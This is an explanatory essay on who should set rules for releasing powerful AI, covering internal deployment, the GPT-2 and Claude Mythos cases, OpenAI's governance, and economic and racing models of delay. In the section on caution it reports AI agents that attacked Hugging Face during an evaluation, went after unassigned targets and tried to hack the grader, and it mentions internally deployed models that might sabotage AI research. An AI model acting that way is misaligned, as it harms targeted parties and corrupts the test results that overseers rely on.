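# Who should set the rules for releasing powerful AI, and can a nonprofit enforce a safety mission?

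## What a release decision is and who can make it

A release decision is a choice about whether to make an AI system available, when, to whom and with what safeguards. A handful of companies build the most capable systems, and so far each has mostly made this choice for its own models. That arrangement has come under strain because newer models have abilities with obvious harmful uses, such as breaking into computer networks, and because their developers need very large sums from investors who expect a return.

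People often propose leaving control over AI releases to a nonprofit, the market or government. A nonprofit with a mission written into its founding documents could control the company and refuse a release that endangers the mission. Market pressure could govern releases, with customers, investors, insurers and rivals rewarding developers whose products prove safe. Government could set conditions for release, as it does for new medicines, and forbid releases that fail to meet them. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is the main test of the nonprofit option because a nonprofit has controlled it, at least formally, for its whole history.

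### Four separate decisions

The word "release" is often used for four different decisions a developer makes: to train a model, to let its own staff and systems use it, to offer it to selected outsiders, and to offer it to everyone or, going further, publish its weights. The weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

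METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that training a model can be dangerous in itself. Once the weights exist, someone can steal them, and halting further training does not remove that risk. A developer that regrets offering a model to the public can switch off the service, but it still has to guard the weights for as long as it keeps them.

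Internal deployment, the use of a model by its developer's own staff and systems, comes next, usually well before any outsider sees the model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) starts from the expectation that the most advanced systems will first be used inside the companies that build them. Internal versions often have fewer restraints than the public version. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and internal systems with permission to read private code, write new code and start training runs. An employee could misuse such a system. The system could also pursue a goal nobody intended and, in one example from METR, might sabotage further AI research. A safety test just before public release would be too late to prevent either problem during internal use.

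A rule that takes effect only at public release doesn't cover a developer's internal use of a model, and legislators have only partly closed this gap. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on advanced AI, both define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, which is when the developer must publish a transparency report. Both also require large developers to send regulators confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, and to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively", as Kwon and Casper point out. A federal bill they examine would prohibit deployment that breaks its rules, but it counts only release "outside the custody of the developer", so the prohibition wouldn't apply to a model kept in-house. They read the European Union's AI Act as covering most internal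 deployment, while *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats this as an open question.

Models used only inside a company are also harder to regulate in practice, because they don't generate the user complaints, outside research and press coverage that public products do. A regulator learns of them from the company or from a whistleblower.

A developer can give outsiders access in several ways. It can keep the model on its own or a partner's machines and let customers send requests through a chat window or an API, which connects their software to the model. It can open that service to anyone who pays or restrict it to approved organisations. In either case, it keeps control of the model. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a host can still monitor use, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, cut off a customer or discontinue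 the model after release.

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up all of those powers over each downloaded copy. Anyone who downloads the model can train it further for another purpose, remove its safety mechanisms and pass the result on without the developer knowing. If the developer discovers a danger a month later, it can delete its own copy and ask others to do the same, but it can't force them to. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* also lists benefits of open weights, including private use on one's own machines, independent auditing, adaptation to neglected languages and less dependence on a few suppliers. These benefits are substantial, and for a weak model they may well be enough to justify publishing the weights.

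The question is harder to settle for strong models, and open models are no longer far behind closed ones. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before publishing it in August 2025. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a measure of practical know-how relevant to biological risk. This is one measure at one time, but it suggests that publishing weights can now mean releasing abilities close to the best available.

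### Rules and decisions

A release rule is a standard set in advance that a release decision must meet. Developers put most of their rules into a safety framework, a published document that sets out the safeguards required at each level of dangerous capability. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy and describes it as voluntary.

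Suppose a model crosses a framework's threshold if, in a test, it breaks into at least three of ten fully updated company networks without human help. No outsider may use a model past the threshold until it has a safeguard, a filter that stops at least 99 of every 100 test requests for such attacks. A new model breaks into four networks, and its filter stops 97 of every 100 requests, so the rule forbids release. Engineers then improve the filter until it stops 99, and the rule permits release.

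The rule does not require release. The chief executive might still hold the model back because the tenth network belonged to a hospital, or because a rival's model has just caused a scare. The rule also depends on earlier judgements. People had to choose three networks rather than two and decide how hard the testers should try. The testers' effort matters because a model that breaks into two networks this week may break into a third once they write better instructions. As drafted, the rule also lets the company's own staff use the model without a filter.

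Real thresholds are vaguer than this. One of Anthropic's is whether a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document of test results that accompanies the model, Anthropic concedes that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes that threshold, and it applied filters and access controls regardless. Its February 2026 policy also relies less on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on an overall estimate of risk. That may reflect what the company knows more accurately, but it also makes a breach harder for an outsider to prove, because the limit is less definite.

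The difference between a rule and a decision has legal consequences at OpenAI. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* quotes the terms that Delaware's attorney general secured in 2025, which let a committee of the nonprofit's board halt a release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". Under those terms, the committee can do more than check whether the company has followed its own framework.

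### GPT-2, 2019

The best-known early case of a developer holding back a language model is GPT-2, which OpenAI trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI announced the model in February 2019 but declined to publish the full version, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" (quoted in ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model*, 2019). According to MIT Technology Review, some researchers thought this was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt. The magazine also reports that OpenAI began to call its approach a "staged release" only in May, three months after it had declined to publish the full model.

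The stages were based on model size, which developers measure by the number of parameters, also called weights. OpenAI published a version with 124 million parameters in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Between the last two stages, it also gave four research organisations access to the full model for study, while the public had only the smaller versions.

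OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of its text out of ten, and OpenAI reported the results in November. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI gave the small size of the last increase, 0.19 compared with 0.65 for the step before, as a reason to release the full model. The best argument for releasing in stages is that a developer can measure the effects of one release before making the next, which matters because nobody can recall published weights.

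A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but the company had estimated in August that a detector might need to reach 99.9% or better in real use.

OpenAI saw no strong evidence that GPT-2 was misused. The model may have been harmless, the delay may have helped, or misuse may have gone unnoticed, and the company admitted that it could not be aware of every threat. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, which limited what the delay could achieve. Several other developers of similar models, including Hugging Face, also chose to hold back their larger versions. Without that restraint, OpenAI's refusal would have delayed public access to such models very little.

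### Claude Mythos Preview, 2026

Seven years later, Anthropic held back a model for a much more specific reason. Before giving its staff wide access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the company ran a 24-hour review, its first of this kind, to check that the model would not damage internal systems. Internal use began on February 24, 2026. In testing after that, the model found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to a program's developers, in major operating systems and web browsers.

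On April 7 Anthropic announced that it would offer the model to selected organisations for defensive work and had no plan to make it generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Amazon's cloud service, one of the routes to the model, admitted customers from an "allow-list", according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). Anthropic reasoned that skill at finding flaws helps both attackers and defenders, so defenders should have time to repair their software first.

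Outsiders could check part of this because Anthropic described three flaws that the software's maintainers had already repaired, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. For many of the remaining flaws, it published only a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint that would let it prove later what it had known. Zvi writes in *Claude Mythos*, a commentary on the system card, that Anthropic could name the danger, unlike OpenAI in 2019, which did not know what it had in GPT-2.

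Anthropic's management chose not to release the model generally, although the company's framework allowed it. According to a footnote in the system card, the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", and Anthropic concludes in the same document that catastrophic risks remained low. Most people would probably call this a good use of discretion, but the framework would not have stopped managers who preferred to sell the model. While withholding the model from general release, Anthropic used it heavily inside the company for coding and data generation, according to its separate risk assessment.

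The government also came to have a say. At the end of April the White House opposed the company's plan to extend access to 120 companies, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). The Decoder reports that the White House was partly worried that more users would leave too little computing capacity for the government's use of the model. Anthropic told Axios, in *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), that capacity was "not a constraint". It later invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

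Then, on June 12, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fortune (2026) reports that the order extended to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer. In the statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, the company complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The government later lifted the controls. Anthropic could disable the models for everyone only because it hosted them and had not published the weights.

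A release decision also covers which safeguards a model has and who can use it. *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas and is meant for broad release, while Mythos goes only to organisations that Anthropic has vetted.

### The legal forms, and OpenAI's history

Who inside a company may make release decisions depends on its legal form. A corporation has a board, a small group of directors who have final authority over it and can dismiss the chief executive. Directors owe a fiduciary duty, so they must act loyally and carefully for the organisation and not for themselves. In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the directors and are the main beneficiaries of that duty.

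A nonprofit may earn money but may not distribute profits to owners. It must use its assets for a stated purpose, so its directors owe their loyalty to that purpose. Because a nonprofit has no shareholders who could sue a board that strays from its purpose, enforcement falls largely to the state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, who supervises charities on the public's behalf. A public benefit corporation (PBC), such as Anthropic, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a public benefit named in its charter.

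OpenAI has combined these forms in different ways. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. That may be why ADTmag called OpenAI a nonprofit in its coverage of GPT-2 that year, while MIT Technology Review called it a for-profit in its own. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days. On October 28, 2025, after almost a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the subsidiary had become OpenAI Group PBC and the nonprofit had become the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation then owned 26% of the company's shares, slightly less than Microsoft. According to OpenAI's *Our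 structure*, the Foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time.

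## Belief in AI's benefits and caution about its risks

Two people can accept OpenAI's mission, read the same test results and still disagree about whether to release a model. OpenAI's 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, restates the aim of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that "benefits all of humanity" and defines AGI more exactly as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This aim can support arguments for either release or delay. A director who expects the next model to speed up cancer research can argue that every month of delay keeps a benefit from humanity, while one who fears that the same model would help someone make a pathogen can argue that releasing it doesn't benefit all of humanity.

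Elsewhere in the Charter, OpenAI commits itself to the research needed to make AGI safe and says its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. But it also says it has to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because policy work and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. The mission statement in the nonprofit's tax filings has become less specific. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, compared the wording year by year and found that in 2024 OpenAI deleted almost all of it, leaving one sentence that doesn't mention safety.

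### The promise to stop competing

In the Charter's most unusual commitment, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The company would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI says it worries that late-stage development could become a race without time for adequate safety precautions.

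Suppose OpenAI estimates that a rival with a good safety record has a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. That meets the typical trigger. OpenAI's managers could still argue that their own chance is 70%, so the rival isn't about to build it first, or that the rival isn't "value-aligned" because it keeps its best models for a few large companies. OpenAI would judge both arguments itself, at the point when stopping would cost it most, after investors had paid for the data centres.

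By 2026 this case was no longer far-fetched. Early that year Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that world-transforming AI could be two years away, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*. In September Karpf (2026), a critic of Anthropic, judged in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning the race. OpenAI has not announced that any rival meets the condition.

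OpenAI's newer principles omit the promise. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. He doesn't say what would trigger this or name anyone to whom OpenAI would give way. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI will no longer step aside for a safer competitor. That goes a little beyond the evidence, since the Charter, which contains the promise, was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. But if OpenAI meant to keep such a demanding promise, it would probably have repeated it in the newer principles.

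### The case for speed

The most direct argument for releasing sooner is that people die waiting for cures AI could help find. Amodei himself takes this argument seriously. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) predicts that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years. If he is even roughly right, delaying the whole field by a year would lead to millions more deaths.

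It's not clear that delaying one model would hold back AI's benefits. People would still have last year's model, and probably a competitor's new one. A drug that AI helps to discover also needs years of clinical trials, so holding back a model for two months doesn't delay a cure by two months. This objection works against most claims about a single release, but it does little against the same claim about an industry-wide slowdown, which would delay every later model too.

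A second argument is that developers and the public learn about a model by using it. Altman calls this approach iterative deployment, in which society adapts to each level of capability and prepares for the next. He now describes OpenAI's nervousness about publishing GPT-2 as "a misplaced worry" that happened to lead the company to this strategy. But learning from mistakes works only when the mistakes are small enough to recover from. GPT-2 wrote passable paragraphs, and its harmlessness is very weak evidence that a model able to break into networks is safe to release. A developer can also learn a good deal from limited use, as Anthropic did by giving Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders first.

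Amodei makes a more convincing version of the learning argument. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to show the behaviour that safety researchers needed to study. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. On this view, moving fast was right until models became worth studying, which they now are.

Another argument for building powerful AI is that a less careful rival will otherwise build it. Amodei writes that if companies like his refuse to build the technology, they deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. Other groups replicated GPT-2 quickly, which gives this argument some support. But every developer can make the same argument about the others, and if they all act on it, they all go faster. The argument also assumes that the developer making it is the careful one. In a second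 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

OpenAI also makes an argument about power. Its *Built for broad benefit*, from June 2026, argues that the future is safer when many people hold the technology and can build defences with it. Altman had written on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" quality, and that the remedy is for nobody to have the ring. That is a fair reason to distrust a company that keeps its best model to itself. But the argument applies poorly to abilities that let one attacker do more damage than many defenders can repair, such as making a new pathogen, which Altman himself says needs a society-wide defence.

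### The case for caution

The case for caution is that some harms can't be undone. A company can replace a bad product, but nobody can recall an engineered virus. Critics usually point out that most releases carry no such risk, and that a death from an untreated disease is irreversible too. That is a good argument about ordinary releases, but it doesn't apply to a disaster large enough to destroy the society that would otherwise have recovered and found the cure later.

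The argument also relies on the weakness of safety tests. In July 2026 an evaluation itself caused an accident when OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei describes a swarm that went after targets nobody had assigned to it and tried to corrupt the test's result by hacking the "grader", the program that was scoring it. No test will ever prove a model safe, and a rule that waits for proof would forbid every release, so it is unreasonable to demand certainty. But one can still demand that developers not treat a clean result as strong evidence when the model has a motive and the means to produce one.

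Finally, as models get stronger, the safety of the last release is weaker and weaker evidence that the next will be safe. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked machines, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Sceptics can point out that such predictions have failed before, most obviously with GPT-2, and that defenders will have stronger models too. Amodei accepts the second point and expects AI to be among the best tools against badly built AI. Whether defence keeps up is an empirical question, and the answer may well be different for human bodies than for software, which its owners can patch in a day.

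### When delay pays

Both sides can state their disagreement as one calculation. Delay pays when

*reduction in the chance of disaster × loss in a disaster > benefits forgone by waiting.*

In this hypothetical example, a developer believes that releasing its model today carries a 2% chance of a disaster that kills 10 million people. Another year of testing would lower the chance to 1.5%, but 20,000 people would die that year whom the model's medical uses would have saved. The extra testing would prevent an expected 50,000 deaths from disaster (0.5% of 10 million), which is more than 20,000, so the developer should wait. The table changes one assumption at a time, and each change carries over to the rows below.

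| Assumption | Reduction in chance | Deaths in a disaster | Deaths from waiting | Expected deaths avoided by waiting | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | 0.5 points | 10 million | 20,000 | 50,000 | Wait |
| Testing achieves less | 0.1 points | 10 million | 20,000 | 10,000 | Release |
| A disaster kills everyone | 0.1 points | 8 billion | 20,000 | 8 million | Wait |
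| AI would halve the world's deaths | 0.1 points | 8 billion | 30 million | 8 million | Release |

The 2% doesn't appear in the table. On this calculation, someone who puts the risk at 50% and thinks another year wouldn't change it has no reason to wait, while someone who puts it at 1% and thinks a year's work would halve it has a good reason to. So a board can't decide what to do next from an estimate of the danger alone, such as the 22% chance of an AI takeover that the safety researcher Paul Christiano gave in 2023.

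Any of the three quantities can reverse the answer, but the reduction in the chance of disaster usually matters most, because people know least about it and because it can be negative. It becomes negative if the starting case also includes a careless rival with a one-in-four chance of releasing a similar model during the year, and that model carries a 5% chance of disaster. The overall chance of disaster after waiting is then three quarters of 1.5% plus a quarter of 5%, or about 2.4%, compared with 2% from releasing today. Waiting reduces the risk only if the rival's chance of releasing first is below one in seven.

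This calculation assumes that only the first release matters, which favors the case for speed. In practice, a careless rival may release its model even if a careful company releases first. The calculation still shows why so many proposals to slow down involve companies doing so together. If an agreement also binds the rival, the calculation is the same as in the starting case.

### Growth against extinction

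Economists have worked out the trade-off in more detail. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones of Stanford (2023) imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of human extinction each year, and asks how long a society should keep using it.

The answer depends on how many years' consumption a year of life is worth. Jones takes this to be about six in the United States today. One more year of AI gains people 10% of a year's consumption. It also carries a 1% chance of losing something worth six years' consumption, an expected loss of 6% of a year's consumption. The gain is larger than the expected loss, so they continue. As they grow richer, they value staying alive more relative to extra goods, and they should stop once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption.

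How soon society should stop running the AI depends on risk aversion, which in this model means how quickly additional wealth loses its value. The mildest case Jones considers is log utility (a risk-aversion coefficient of 1), where every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. Society then runs the AI for 40 years, which makes consumption about 55 times higher and brings the accumulated chance of extinction to about one in three. With a coefficient of 2, society stops after about four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of about 4%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the loss in the first year is 12%, which exceeds the 10% gain, so society should never start.

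In a lecture summarised by Markus' Academy (2023), Jones also presented a model in which AI lengthens lives. In this model, even quite risk-averse people may accept a much larger chance of extinction, because a very rich person gains little from more goods but another decade of life doesn't lose its value in the same way. The case for developing AI quickly is therefore far stronger when based on medical benefits than on wealth.

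In the simple model the annual risk is fixed, so waiting never makes the AI safer. Amodei rejects this assumption, writing that building AI isn't like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a set probability of disaster, because developers' choices change the odds. Jones has since taken up the same point in a paper that asks how much society should spend to reduce the risk. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), which lists that paper, he draws a comparison with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of its output in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

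Another extension, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (effective altruists), adds the option of a pause. Its author later found that a coding error had made the program stop at a local optimum instead of the best overall solution. With the error corrected, a pause is optimal in some cases.

### Learning and racing

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, economists at MIT, allow for learning about a technology's risks in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). In their model, a new technology raises productivity in many sectors, but nobody knows at first whether it can cause a disaster. If a disaster comes, the sectors already using the technology suffer damage, and some of them can't switch back to the old one. Each year without a disaster makes society a little more confident that the technology is safe, so the best policy is to adopt it slowly at first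 and then faster.

They find, counterintuitively, that when the damage would grow in proportion to the productivity gains, a technology that promises faster growth should be adopted more slowly, because society has more to lose if things go wrong. They also find that firms adopt too quickly if they don't bear all of the damage. Their argument is the best formal support for releasing in stages, though a year without serious harm is reassuring only if the next model resembles the last. If each generation can do things its predecessor couldn't, much of the confidence has to be rebuilt.

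Neither of these models includes a rival. *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman first circulated in 2013, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI turns out safe. Safety slows a team down, so its score in the race is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 minus its "enmity", a measure of how much it minds losing.

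When two teams know each other's ability, the stronger one can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between them. If it tried to be any safer, the weaker team would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, so the winning AI has a 60% chance of causing a disaster. With the same lead, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 if enmity is at its maximum of 1, but the leader can be perfectly safe if enmity is 0.2.

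This is a small model with a very simplified idea of safety, and I wouldn't put weight on its numbers, but it explains the Charter's promise well. A company that commits itself to helping a safer rival is declaring that it doesn't much mind losing, which lets the leader slow down. A less welcome result is that more information about everyone's capabilities can make the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is slightly behind knows how much safety to give up.

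Bostrom returned to the question in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, since everyone now alive will die of something unless medicine improves enormously. Counting only the interests of people alive today, he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to build superintelligence quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, but he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

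The same philosopher had argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. In that paper, he counted all the people who might live in the future. Two directors could agree on every fact about a model and still reach opposite conclusions if only one of them counts those people. OpenAI's Charter leaves open whether "all of humanity" includes future people.

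### The calls to slow down in 2026

In September 2026 the heads of the leading companies began to say in public that AI was advancing too fast. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause, coordinated with rival companies, at a staff meeting. Around the same time, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" and linked its central phrase to a public letter called "Pacing the Frontier". He said he had changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what misaligned agents might do.

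Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, with outside evaluators working inside the companies to check, but he does not propose halting training. He then wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and governments to seek an agreement that includes authoritarian states. He thinks "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, and he wants coordination so that a rival doesn't cancel that reduction.

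The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Altman's reply, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Altman promised to admit evaluators as well. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also endorsed the essay. But according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. That is close to the opposite of what Amodei asked for, and it would not address the risks of theft and internal use.

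President Trump refused, saying "Whoever wins AI wins," as quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. This is the argument about the careless rival applied to a country instead of a company, and it has the same strength and weakness. China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve Washington's dominance. Amodei had given some grounds for this accusation, since he wants China to cooperate on safety but also wants to deny it advanced chips.

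On November 30 both companies went further. Amodei proposed legislation that would include a waiting period before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successors. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) puts the proposed wait at 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days, although Amodei said it could grow. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The company kept smaller research runs going, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that these will make up some of the lost time.

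Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass people. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve, but developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control over the future, as quoted in People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. They also promised to publish OpenAI's progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. *Racing to the Precipice* argues that such information can make a race worse. It might still help if the companies agreed to stop at the thresholds it measures.

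Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei calls a full stop infeasible and undesirable, but says he would stop if he came to believe nobody could build AI safely. So Amodei and Casar disagree mostly about whether time and testing can make such a system controllable. OpenAI's position on that point is surprisingly close to Casar's. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, the company accepts that humans may be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it is far beyond their understanding.

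### What a financial stake does to the judgement

Nearly all the industry figures quoted here stand to gain or lose a great deal of money. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public on November 19, eleven days before Amodei's second essay. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but doubts that someone whose company is ahead in AI development should decide how fast it proceeds.

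A financial stake changes the calculation because a company keeps part of the benefit and bears only part of the loss. Suppose that waiting a year would cost society $30 billion, of which $20 billion is one company's profit, and would cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by half a percentage point. Waiting would save society $50 billion on average, more than the $30 billion it would cost, so society should wait. But the company can lose at most the $1 trillion it is worth, so waiting would save its owners only $5 billion on average and cost them $20 billion. Even if they are honest, well informed and fond of humanity, they would still be better off financially, on average, if the company didn't wait.

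OpenAI once tried to address this by capping its shareholders' returns. It explained in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that the cap was meant to remove the incentive to seek unlimited gains and risk "deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous". If a cap let the owners in the illustration keep only $4 billion of the $20 billion, they too would be better off waiting. OpenAI gave up the cap in its 2025 restructuring.

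Companies can also gain financially from a slowdown. An agreement that froze everyone's position would benefit the company in the lead, and a reputation for caution may win customers and recruits. OpenAI was short of computing capacity when Altman raised the idea of a joint pause, and Siddiqui notes that it had just stopped new sign-ups for its $200 subscription. What a speaker gives up before anyone else has agreed to do the same is therefore more useful evidence than whether they have an interest.

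On that test, Anthropic's six-week delay carries some weight, as does OpenAI's September pause in training and evaluation, which OpenAI says put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Neither is much evidence about a longer delay, and six months with a rival close behind would be a much harder test. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, published by the Bulgarian outlet Actualno, reports that Anthropic's shares rose 5% on the day of Amodei's second essay and that both companies went on releasing advanced models. One day's trading can't show what investors thought of the delay, but they clearly didn't punish Anthropic for it.

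Taking the decision away from shareholders removes their incentive to release a model too soon, but it can create an incentive to wait too long. An official who approves a model that causes a disaster will lose their job, but if delaying a model makes a cure arrive a year late, nobody will trace the resulting deaths to the delay.

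## What gives anyone the right to decide

Even a decision-maker with better incentives than a shareholder or a nervous official would need a right to decide for everyone else. Suppose a company has built a model that, if released now, would bring several medical treatments forward by a year and save 200,000 lives. It might also help someone start a pandemic that kills 80 million people, about 1% of humanity. A year's work would remove that danger, but the 200,000 patients would die in the meantime.

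Specialists who have studied the model disagree about the chance of a pandemic. The most worried put it at 1 in 100, so they expect release to kill 800,000 people on average, four times as many as it would save. The least worried put it at 1 in 10,000, or 8,000 expected deaths, and think delay would be a terrible mistake. Somebody has to choose which estimate to act on, and both releasing and delaying the model put other people's lives at risk.

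### Five tests of a rightful decision-maker

People who argue about who should set the rules for releasing powerful AI usually rely on one or two of five tests. Decision-makers have the *consent of those affected* if the people who bear the risk have agreed to it, or at least to the procedure for deciding. They have *competence* if they can judge the benefits and dangers about as well as anyone available. They have *independence from gain* if neither releasing nor withholding the AI would make them richer or more powerful. They have *accountability for error* if the people they harm can demand an explanation and then dismiss them, punish them or win compensation. They have the *ability to act in time* if they can stop a release before the harm happens, which may mean within hours.

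Consent is the hardest of these to pin down. It can completely change the moral character of an act. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (2022) points out that it is the difference between borrowing and stealing. Philosophers since John Locke have used the "consent of the governed" to explain why governments have authority, although hardly anyone has literally agreed to be governed. The same paper discusses the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, who thought that a government's legitimacy depends on its moral character and not merely on people's consent. That is a sensible fix for governments, but it is risky here because the company could claim that everyone would have agreed to the release if they had understood it. People who believe the 1-in-100 estimate would not have agreed.

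The tests also conflict. The engineers who trained the model know it best, but they own shares in the company that wants to sell it. Consulting the public takes months, but whoever discovers a customer using the model to design a virus has to cut off access the same day. Accountability and independence conflict too. A judge with lifetime tenure is independent because nobody can punish an unpopular ruling, whereas an elected minister answers to voters and so has a reason to please them.

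Accountability is also weaker when the harm is very large, because the threat of dismissal means little if a disaster destroys the institutions that could dismiss anyone. For the worst risks, decision-makers would have to answer to someone before they act.

### The argument from affected interests

The democratic argument starts from the people at risk:

1. If a decision significantly affects people, they should be able to influence it.
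2. Releasing the model exposes everyone to a risk of death, and exposure to a serious risk is a significant effect even if the disaster never happens.
3. So everyone exposed should be able to influence the decision to release it.

Political theorists call the first premise the all-affected principle. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, attribute its appeal to its simplicity. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, adds that people without a say are likely to be subject to forces they have little or no control over.

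Giving everyone affected a say can't mean giving each of them a veto, because one frightened person could then block the release and one dying patient could block the delay. Waiting affects these patients at least as much as release affects everyone else, so the argument for giving affected people a say supports a procedure in which both groups count, rather than favouring caution.

The people affected by a decision may not all count equally. Someone with six months to live has far more at stake this year than a healthy thirty-year-old. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby consider whether people's votes should carry more weight the more a decision affects them. They also discuss Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca's proposal to give everyone the same total voting power and let each person divide it among decisions. The dying patient could then use all of it on the medical model.

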